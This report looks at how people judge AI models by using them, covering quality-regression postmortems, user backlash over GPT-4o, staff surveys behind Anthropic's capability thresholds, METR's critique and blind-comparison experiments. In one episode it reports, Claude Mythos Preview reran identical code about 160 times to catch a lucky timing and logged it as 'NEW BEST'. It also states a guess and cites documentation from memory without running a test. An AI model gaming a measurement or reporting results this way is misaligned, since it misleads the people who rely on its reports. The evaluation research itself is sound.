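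Users' figures for the decline varied widely. One viral post put it at 67%. The chief executive of the security company TrustedSec told Forbes that it had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% came from one evaluation of one of the three faults, so it doesn't refute the larger numbers, but the total decline can't be determined from these figures.

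One popular piece of evidence that Opus 4.6 had got worse was wrong. On April 12, the company BridgeMind announced that the model had fallen from second place to tenth on its test of how often models make things up, and called this proof that it was "nerfed". Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had slipped only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single answer. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active on April 12, except for people running an older version of the program. However, the changelog that VentureBeat cites for April 7 lists only business customers and people with API keys, so individual subscribers may have had the lower effort setting for longer. BridgeMind's users may have had other good reasons to think Claude Code had got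 worse that spring.

Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It will release changes that might make the model less intelligent more gradually. Putting staff on the public build is probably the easiest of these measures, though it wouldn't have revealed this bug quickly, because the display change hid the bug in that build too.

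### Faults in the servers

Anthropic had been through something similar the previous summer, when the faults lay in the servers that run its models. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, which describes three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of that model's requests.
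- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days, and of Sonnet 4 for about a week. Users saw odd characters or broken code.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Rerunning a task can be misleading when a fault affects only some requests. Even in the worst hour of the routing error, 84% of requests went to the right servers, so a person who got a bad answer and tried again in a new session would usually have got a normal one and might have blamed chance. The routing also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first message, so one user could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing wrong.

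Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline. The postmortem, quoted and discussed in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, attributes this partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final result may give full marks to an answer despite a strange detour that a person watching the model work would notice. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by September 12, more than a month after the first requests were misrouted.

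OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool Codex that October, with a less clear result. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), reports of worse performance had increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. Neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics gave any immediate sign of a problem. OpenAI nevertheless moved all its staff to the same set-up as its customers and had a group of engineers spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

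The team found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. Accuracy fell when Codex had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to make room for more. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also noticed that users were connecting more and more outside tools to Codex, although the team's evaluations favoured simple set-ups. Some users may therefore have been getting worse results because of their own changes.

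The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, an outside developer, traces it to a security measure released on October 1. Codex runs other programs to do its work, and the measure changed the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that these programs received. The programs could then fall back to another way of working without showing an error message. The fault appeared only in the public release and only on computers set up in certain ways. Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, with measurements and steps to reproduce it, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. The fault probably explains only some of the complaints. But it shows that when good engineers investigate and find no large fault, this is weaker evidence that nothing changed than it may appear.

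### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI misjudged how users would react when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users had lost a way of working that suited them, and others felt they had lost a companion. One user wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped them through anxiety and depression.

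This was hard to predict from the usual measurements. In a later column, Platformer called GPT-5 clearly superior at coding, creative writing and other tasks, and often faster. OpenAI also said the new model was less sycophantic, which looked like a plain improvement after April. But some of the warmth people valued may have been hard to separate from the flattery others had complained about.

By Sunday, August 10, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Verge that not continuing to offer the old model for a while had been "a miss" and that the level of attachment had surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). He also noted "just how polarized users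 can be" (quoted in Futurism's *What Obsession?*). Some people loved GPT-4o, and others felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better.

A small group of testers, too, could easily have missed how people would feel about losing GPT-4o. An employee who tries a new model for a day knows the old one is still available, and is unlikely to have relied on it through something like a divorce. To find out, OpenAI would have had to ask the people who used GPT-4o most, or take it away from a few of them first.

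OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that their feedback had shaped the personality of later models. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people, and most users couldn't have chosen the model because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. People protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

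### Did GPT-4 work less in winter?

Late in 2023, many people thought GPT-4 had become lazy because it gave shorter answers and told users to do parts of a job themselves. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended any such change. Some users then proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's instructions include the date, so its behaviour could in principle depend on the time of year.

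Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested the idea. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that put the date in either May or December. According to his post, reproduced by Willison (2023), the answers had an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group. That is a difference of 5%, and the p-value was below 0.00000023. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the date had no effect.)

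Others had trouble reproducing Lynch's result. One attempt, described in BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, used 80 answers for each month and got a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* found Lynch's explanation fairly convincing but mentioned a critic, the researcher Ian Arawjo. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the theory "not proven".

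The failed replication is weaker evidence against Lynch than it looks. His p-value corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, so the standard error was about 212 / 5.2 ≈ 41. With 477 answers in each group, this implies a standard deviation of about 630 for individual answers. With the replication's 80 answers in each group, the standard error would have been about 630 × √(2/80) ≈ 100. A true difference of 212, the size Lynch found, would then be only 2.1 standard errors, and the replication would have had nearly a one in two chance of missing it.

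Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the small difference could be due to chance. Lynch's p-value is evidence against that, but a p-value accounts only for random sampling variation. Lynch used a single prompt, and a date might shorten answers to one programming task without affecting answers to other requests. BestHub notes that measuring length in characters can also give different results from measuring it in tokens.

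People were complaining that the model refused to do the job, so even a solid finding that its answers were 5% shorter would have explained little. OpenAI also said that a change may affect only some prompts and be difficult to detect. The complaints may therefore have had a real cause, possibly the November update. The winter theory was probably wrong about the cause, and it spread because it was a good story with a very small p-value.

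### A remark specific enough to count

Staff impressions led to a much clearer answer in November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and "gremlin" 52%.

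No evaluation had flagged the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI considered it harmless at first, but it increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other answers. One of the reward signals used to train that personality had favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting.

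The researcher's remark was easier to check than the unease about GPT-4o in April, though it was no more perceptive and concerned something far less important. It was about a word, and anyone with access to the logs could count how often that word appeared. The testers who felt that HH was slightly off gave their colleagues nothing specific to measure. If one of them had said that the model praised bad ideas, the team could have written 50 bad business plans that afternoon and compared how often the old and new versions praised them.

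### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists who study detection, such as how well a radar operator spots aircraft, sort outcomes by whether the person reported something and whether it was there. Reporting something that was there is a hit, reporting something that wasn't is a false alarm, and failing to report something that was there is a miss. An incident can appear twice in the table below because staff and users often had different impressions of it.

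| | Real change | No real change |
|---|---|---|
| Impression of a change | Hits: expert testers and users on GPT-4o in April 2025; users on Claude Code in 2026; users on the server faults of 2025; staff and users on the goblins; users on the loss of GPT-4o | False alarms: BridgeMind's "nerfed" claim; probably the theory that GPT-4 worked less in winter |
| No impression of a change | Misses: Anthropic's staff on the Claude Code bug and, for weeks, on the server faults | Correct silence: two extra line breaks that OpenAI had unknowingly added to Codex requests, with no effect on performance |

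Hits are the most common entry in the table, but this doesn't show how often impressions are right. A company usually publishes a postmortem when many people have complained, the complaints have proved justified, and it has a fix to announce. It is unlikely to publish one when an employee says a model feels worse and a rerun shows that it isn't. Misses are scarce because outsiders can learn about one only after somebody has discovered it. OpenAI found the line breaks only because it was searching everything for the cause of the Codex complaints.

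Calculating how often impressions are right requires counting the false alarms as well as the hits. Five published hits could have come from six impressions or from six hundred, which would make the accuracy about 83% or less than 1%. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought one of the server faults was notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, but this is also an impression, though from someone who follows these disputes closely.

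The Codex investigation comes closest to giving a total. Tibo says the team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day, and by the end of the week it had found a handful of faults. Hundreds of people could have run into the same fault, and some reports must have concerned ordinary bugs, so these figures don't show that nearly all the reports were wrong. A company could work out how often impressions are wrong by recording each one on the day it arrives and later adding whether reruns confirmed it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a record.

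## Surveys of people who judge models by using them

Surveys show how people test a model, and Anthropic has used very small ones to help decide whether a new model is dangerous. But they collect only opinions, so they can't replace a record of which impressions turned out to be right.

### How users say they test models

Itzhak and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers through social media sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 47% were AI experts, another 47% had some other technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. When asked whether they had ever vibe-tested a model, 82% said yes and only two people said no. The definition they had read included noticing, even unconsciously, whether a model "feels" good to work with, so it is hard to see how a daily user could answer no.

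Nearly three-quarters of those who described their methods tried tasks from their own work, and 65% compared the answers of different models. About half checked the tone or personality, and 45% gave vague instructions to see how the model handled them. Only 39% reran the same prompt to see whether the answer was stable, and the rest would have trouble telling a real change from an unlucky answer. About half improvised their prompts, while 10% had a consistent set. People who improvise have to compare a new answer with their memory of an earlier answer to a different task.

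Correctness was the most popular criterion for judging answers (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the person's own way of working (41%). Tone came next at 33%, and 20% chose stability.

When asked whether they had *ever* found a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, 86% said yes (apparently 38 of the 44 people who answered). One such model in years of daily use is enough for a yes. When asked how closely their impressions usually matched the benchmarks, half of them chose 5 or 6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

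The survey's introduction may also have influenced the answers. Participants read that the study was about patterns "not captured by standard benchmarks" and were asked to notice usefulness for their work, clarity, tone and the handling of ambiguity. Later, they chose from a similar list when asked what benchmarks fail to measure. Itzhak and colleagues point out how well these answers match what people test for, but some of the match may come from the introduction. They also report that 83% were interested in a tool that automates vibe-testing, like the one they later built, but that figure combines the 33% who said "yes" with the 51% who said "maybe".

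Even with perfectly neutral wording, the 86% would only measure how many people believe there is a gap between scores and experience. A model with high scores may feel poor to someone because the benchmarks missed something important to them, because they got a few bad answers by chance, or because they expected too much after reading the launch post. The survey didn't ask which model had felt different or on what task, so nobody can rerun the task to find out why.

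### Forty public comparisons

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and technology news. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a subjective judgement. The researchers used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to identify and label the individual tests, and then checked the results.

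They found that people vary seven things in their prompts: the kind of task, its difficulty, the amount of real-world context, the role or audience they give the model, how much they leave unsaid, how strict their constraints are, and whether they supply material such as code or a document. In the replies, people look at correctness, clarity, how tiring the text is to read, tone, fit with their work, and friction, meaning that the model resists what they want. They also notice how the model handles ambiguity, whether it is consistent across reruns, how trustworthy it seems, and how human it sounds. The researchers list an eleventh item for replies, how people set up the comparison, though this is part of the method.

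These lists are useful for questioning a tester who gives a vague answer. If a tester finds the new version curt, a colleague can ask whether the tone is cold or whether the model leaves out steps the tester needs. The lists can't show how common each concern is, because the researchers searched for words such as "feels" and "vibes", left out reviews that discussed only benchmark scores, and chose the 40 sources for variety.

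### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

Anthropic has asked its staff whether a new model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company worries that a model able to automate AI research could speed up AI progress dangerously. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, therefore made full automation of that job a threshold for considering stricter safeguards. The system card for Claude Opus 4 already included a staff survey in May 2025. Surveys became more important later that year, when Anthropic's models started to outgrow the automated tests it had used to rule out the danger.

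| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 16, including general research and infrastructure staff | 18 |
| Question, as Anthropic describes it | Could it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Was it more than 50% likely that three months of work on the harness and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | Was it already a drop-in replacement, or could it be after three months of work on the harness? |
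| First answers | None said yes; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 2 said it already was, 3 said likely, 11 said unlikely | 1 said it already was, 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | None reported | All five who hadn't said "unlikely" | None |
| Weight in the conclusion | One input beside automated tests | The main evidence | Less than the company's experience of daily use |

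The Opus 4.5 survey was the most thorough. According to Anthropic, participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes and kept transcripts. The company also decided in advance that it would consider the danger ruled out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the speed-up was below threefold. The rule was lenient, because eight of the 18 participants could have said yes to the first question without changing the result.

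For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such rule. Several of the five people who gave some kind of yes also gave answers that seemed to contradict it, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then summarised the result as "0 of 16" and wrote that its determination rested primarily on the survey. It acknowledged that the case was weaker than for any previous model and prepared an extra report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

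METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) made the wording of the Opus 4.6 survey public. Anthropic had shared the questions with METR and summarised its follow-up conversations. The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards. It began with a statement that staff answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

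METR's more serious objection was that the lowest possible answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. If all sixteen people had thought there was a 45% chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months, the result would have been the same "0 of 16" as if they had all thought it was impossible, even though a 45% chance is not reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

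METR (2026) also objected, in the summary of its original review, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic replied in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. It expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the question was about "modest" improvements to the harness.

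METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's published evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions, which makes it more likely that METR felt free to criticise.

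### What can distort a small survey

Contacting people who gave surprising answers is sensible, and the Opus 4.6 follow-up showed that some of them had misunderstood the question. But nobody contacted the eleven people who said "unlikely", and some of them may have misunderstood it too.

Suppose that five of 15 employees think a model could replace a junior researcher and ten don't, and that one in five of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, but only four of them mean it. If the company talks only to those six, two change their answer and the count falls to four. The company never finds the person who said no by mistake. Talking to all 15 would have given the correct count of five. In this example, the one-sided follow-up replaces an overestimate with an equally large underestimate, even though every conversation was honest and friendly.

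The conversations may also put pressure on people. Anthropic knew who had given which answer, so it could message the five directly. An employee may find it harder to defend a view to a colleague who asks about it than to tick a box in private. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. Still, people who know that an unusual answer leads to a conversation may choose the usual one next time. A company could reduce both problems by having an outsider run the survey and contact either everybody or everybody whose own answers conflict. For example, a person might say that the model can't replace a researcher but makes them eight times as productive.

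Anthropic also had a stake in the result. A yes could have led to expensive safeguards or a delay, and its employees generally benefit when the company does well. However, some joined because they worry about AI, and they might say yes to be cautious. Others may overrate the model out of pride, or dislike the idea that a model could do their job. The overall direction of these biases is unclear, but the survey's wording and the choice of whom to contact both made a reassuring result more likely.

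Sixteen participants is very few, but the number may matter less than these faults. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude. A survey about an unreleased model will usually be smaller, because it has to be finished within days and can include only people with access.

The surveys also did a poor job of distinguishing the models. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of 18 did so for Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, so these two results alone gave no reason to think it was better. The participants and wording differed somewhat, and people may expect more of a junior researcher as models improve.

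### Estimates of speed-up

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive the models made them. The median answer was a 100% increase for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The mean fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for the newer Opus 4.6, probably because Anthropic asked fewer heavy users the second time. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who have barely used a model can't judge it well. A team that wants to learn what a new version can do should probably ask heavy users, while a broader sample is better for estimating how much it will help everyone.

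For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an average speed-up of about four times compared with having no AI at all. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises this figure because Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people had spent answering it. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, lists several things the number could mean:

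- The AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.
- It is as useful as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without it.

The third meaning can be true even when the first is far from true. Suppose an engineer uses the model to build a dashboard in half a day instead of three days. The task went six times as fast, but the engineer would never have built the dashboard by hand, and the company may hardly need it. Redwood's rough guess for the first meaning was 1.55. If Redwood came to believe the figure was four, it would cut its estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from about four years to 1.3 years. The answer to an unpublished question could therefore greatly change a forecast.

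Anthropic warned that speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up research progress by the same amount, partly because experiments also need computing power. Redwood would prefer third parties to run such surveys, and would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings than from a representative sample. METR doubts that people can estimate such effects well, because of its experiments comparing developers' estimates with measured times.

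The 4 for Mythos Preview and the 2.52 for Opus 4.6 shouldn't be compared directly, because 2.52 is an ordinary average and 4 is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers. The two surveys may also have asked different people different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Redwood's post overlooked this, dividing 4 by 2.52 and concluding that the newer model was 59% better for productivity.

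### Verdicts and episodes

All these surveys asked for a verdict, such as yes, no or "four times". A company can also ask people to describe an episode, including what they asked the model to do, what it did, and where it went wrong. Episodes are much harder to count than verdicts, but other people can easily check them, which is almost impossible with a verdict.

Anthropic published three episodes from staff use of Mythos Preview, including the tutorial with the factual errors. In another, an employee asked whether some filler messages in a program were necessary. The model said they weren't and invented a reason somebody might have added them. It then decided that they were necessary and cited documentation from memory. It sent two messages without the filler only when the employee asked it to test this, and they worked. Readers can see from the episode that the model should have run the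 test first, and can try similar questions on the next version.

In the third episode, the model had been making some code run faster. When it ran out of improvements, it did about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST" even though it had noted a typical time of about 7.58. A staff member who saw only the final figure might have reported another improvement.

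Episodes also allow a company to correct exaggerated claims, because it can investigate what happened. It could not do this with an estimate such as "four times as productive". In the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only positive claims. This again creates a bias in one direction, since employees may also have overlooked or underrated some of the model's contributions.

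A collection of failures can't show how often a model fails. Anthropic chose these three because they represented broader problems and were easy to share, but a company that wanted to make a model look weak or strong could choose others. Anthropic has since published less of this evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it again gave its staff's extensive daily use as the most important reason for thinking the model couldn't replace its researchers. It described the model's faults in general terms, such as stating guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, but quoted no examples, so outsiders have to take the company's overall impression largely on trust.

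In a few minutes, a team can ask each tester for the percentage chance that a new version is worse than the old one, and then for a description of the last substantial task they gave the new version. Asking about the last task is probably better than asking about the most memorable one, because people remember spectacular failures more readily than routine successes.

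## Blind comparisons and experiments on expectation

Most of the impressions described so far came from people who knew which model they were using. A tester who knows which answer comes from the new version may favour it after reading the announcement, hearing colleagues praise it, or spending months helping to build it. In a blind comparison, the tester may still hope the new version wins, but doesn't know which answer came from it.

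In the team with the coding assistant, one person could take 20 requests from the week's work, run each through both versions in the same harness, and shuffle the order of each pair of answers. The five colleagues would pick the better answer in each pair and write down why before learning which version wrote it. The person who prepared the pairs shouldn't vote, because they know the labels.

### Karpathy's five prompts

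Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried something similar in public when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. He posted five humorous prompts on X, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, and asked people to vote without telling them which was which. GPT-4.5 got 56% of the votes on the first prompt, 43% on the second and 35% on the third, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*. It also lost the last two, so voters preferred the older model on four of the five prompts.

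Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 on all five. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that he attributed the gap to "high taste", the quality Altman had praised in his testers eleven days earlier. Karpathy thought GPT-4.5's roast was punchier and its rhymes more sophisticated, and that casual readers had missed this. Someone replied that "the voters have poor taste". But Karpathy had run the prompts himself, so he probably knew which model had written each reply when he formed his opinion.

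Other experienced readers disagreed with each other. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger Zvi writes that he read the five pairs without trying to guess which model was which. He chose GPT-4's reply in three of them, where he thought both replies were bad and picked the less awful one. He quotes Nabeel Qureshi, who was shocked by the result for a poem because the difference seemed so obvious to him.

The gap between Karpathy and the voters has at least four possible explanations, and a larger blind test could help distinguish between them.

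| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Karpathy has better taste | He picks GPT-4.5 on most new pairs without seeing the names, and experienced comedy writers independently agree with him |
| He saw what he hoped to see | His preference fades when he can't see the names, and he favours whichever reply carries the name GPT-4.5 |
| The prompts were poor examples | Voters prefer GPT-4.5 on other kinds of request, such as advice or explanations |
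| Five prompts were too few | The voters' preference for GPT-4 fades or reverses over a hundred prompts of the same kind |

Without the outside comedy writers, the explanation based on taste is circular. Zvi warns that taste can easily come to mean whatever people with taste prefer. If Karpathy consistently chose GPT-4.5 in a blind test, this would show that he can tell the models apart and prefers one, but not that his preference is better than the voters'.

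Karpathy's own launch notes, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, give some support to the explanation based on poor examples. Karpathy remembered a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but clear-cut ones were hard to find, even though hardly anyone now doubts that GPT-4 was the better model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's post argued instead that the original GPT-4 would have been a fairer comparison in matters of taste, because OpenAI had optimised its successor for speed, price and benchmarks. Another reader disagreed and thought a big improvement should have been obvious anyway.

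Karpathy wrote that there was an "evaluation crisis" because he no longer knew which benchmarks to trust. He had turned to vibe checks instead, but feared that they were misleading, with "too much opportunity for confirmation bias, too low sample size". (Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and remember whatever supports an existing belief.) His poll dealt with confirmation bias, at least for the voters, but the sample was still small because it included only five prompts, however many people voted.

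### OpenAI's preference rates

In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers had preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. Nathan Labenz, another commentator whom Zvi quotes, said the highest figure was for professional queries. He considered 63% impressive because the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only about 70% to 30%.

A rate of 57% means that the new model loses 43 of every 100 comparisons, so a tester who tries only a few prompts can easily get the opposite result. If most voters would prefer GPT-4.5 on 57% of all prompts like Karpathy's, they would prefer it on at most one prompt in a random set of five about 11% of the time (0.43⁵ + 5 × 0.57 × 0.43⁴ ≈ 0.11). Karpathy's poll and OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible, and the poll is weak evidence that people in general preferred GPT-4.

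The rates also leave out how strongly the testers felt. Zvi wanted to see the results with an "about the same" button, because people forced to choose will pick one of two nearly identical answers. A 57% rate could come from a slight advantage on most queries or a large advantage on a few. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of testers or mention whether they knew which model was which, and its employees or contractors could have had the same hopes as Karpathy.

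### The vote between GPT-5 and GPT-4o

In August 2025, while people were protesting against the removal of GPT-4o, an anonymous developer built a website for comparing it blind with GPT-5. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two replies in each, and then learned which model they had favoured. The developer's post about the site had more than 213,000 views within about a week.

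A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Many technical users liked its directness, while people who used ChatGPT for emotional support, creative work or casual conversation often still chose GPT-4o. These results include only people who chose to share them. Someone who had complained loudly about GPT-5 and then voted for it may have posted the result because it was funny or kept quiet out of embarrassment, and there is no way to know which happened more often.

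The format also gives everybody a result, whether or not they have a preference. A visitor who can't tell the models apart and picks at random will always have a favourite after five rounds, and will have a tie after ten rounds only about a quarter of the time.

The developer had to hide the models' styles as well as their names, and told both models to give short replies without formatting because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". The developer also used the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before it answers. But users were complaining that GPT-5 was cold and curt and that they missed GPT-4o's warm, expansive replies, and the instruction removed much of that difference. The vote was therefore a reasonable test of which model writes better short, plain replies, but a poor test of whether those users were right.

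A team can have the same problem with its own versions. If the new one uses more bullet points, testers will soon recognise it. Removing the bullet points restores the blinding but hides a change that users will see. It is probably best to run the comparison twice, once with the original formatting and once in plain text, and see whether testers prefer the same version each time.

### Blind judges whose standards rise

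People's standards can change even in blind comparisons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie, or both being bad, and they learn the models' names only afterwards. The researchers selected 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that their developers had not changed.

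The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Returning voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher in their first vote than newcomers in 2023. This is probably because people had got used to the better models that came out in the meantime. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so the change seems to have been gradual.

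Chen and colleagues could not read the prompts, which may have become harder in ways their data don't show. But they also found a rise of 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, and changes to the website didn't explain the trend either.

The voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. That share had fallen in 2023, when the site had far fewer votes. This is a good reason for a team to ask testers which of two answers is better, rather than whether an answer is good. A tester's rating of the current version can fall from 8 out of 10 in March to 6 in September even if the model hasn't changed.

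Teams that need absolute ratings can include some answers from an old version in every round. If the ratings of those answers also fall, the testers have become stricter. Chen and colleagues tested this correction by using other models' pairs to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracting it from each model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An old version kept for this purpose would also have helped with GPT-4o in April 2025, when testers had got used to a predecessor that was already sycophantic.

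### False descriptions of an AI

Some researchers have studied expectation by giving people false information about a system and seeing what changes, which is the opposite of blinding. Medical researchers do something similar when they give patients a placebo, such as a sugar pill, to find out how much of a drug's benefit comes from expecting it to work.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve 20 word puzzles online. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and another that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam. A third group expected no help. In fact, nobody got help, and everyone received the same puzzles in random order.

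The researchers analysed the results of 255 people. Those who believed that the AI adapted to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards they still thought they had done better, but their accuracy was no higher. The webcam story had no clear effect on how people rated their own performance. But both groups that believed an AI was involved agreed more strongly that the difficulty had adapted well, even though the difficulty didn't adapt. Their average ratings were 4.30 and 4.00 out of 7, against 3.54 in the third group.

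In a second experiment, 100 people each solved puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. This time they rated their performance higher with the AI, but again they made about as many errors as without it.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told people to expect poor performance from a fake AI, and the participants still worked faster and better than they did without it. By contrast, in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They told the students that AI was improving the mouse in two of the three rounds, and in one of those two, the students also rested their left hand on a fake sensor. The students expected to do better with AI, but their speed and accuracy stayed the same, and afterwards they didn't find the mouse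 easier to use.

The experiment was too small to detect a slight effect. The students could also see at once whether they had hit a target, and expectations are less likely to distort that than a judgment of whether a reply is thoughtful. If this explains the result, testers who run a program and watch it pass or fail need blinding less than testers who judge tone or personality.

### The same model under different names

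Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran the experiment closest to testing a new model version. They recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each of them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of three Claude models of different strengths. Before starting, participants read a web page that introduced a model by name, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw the correct page, a third saw the page for a stronger model from the same company, and the rest saw the page for a weaker one.

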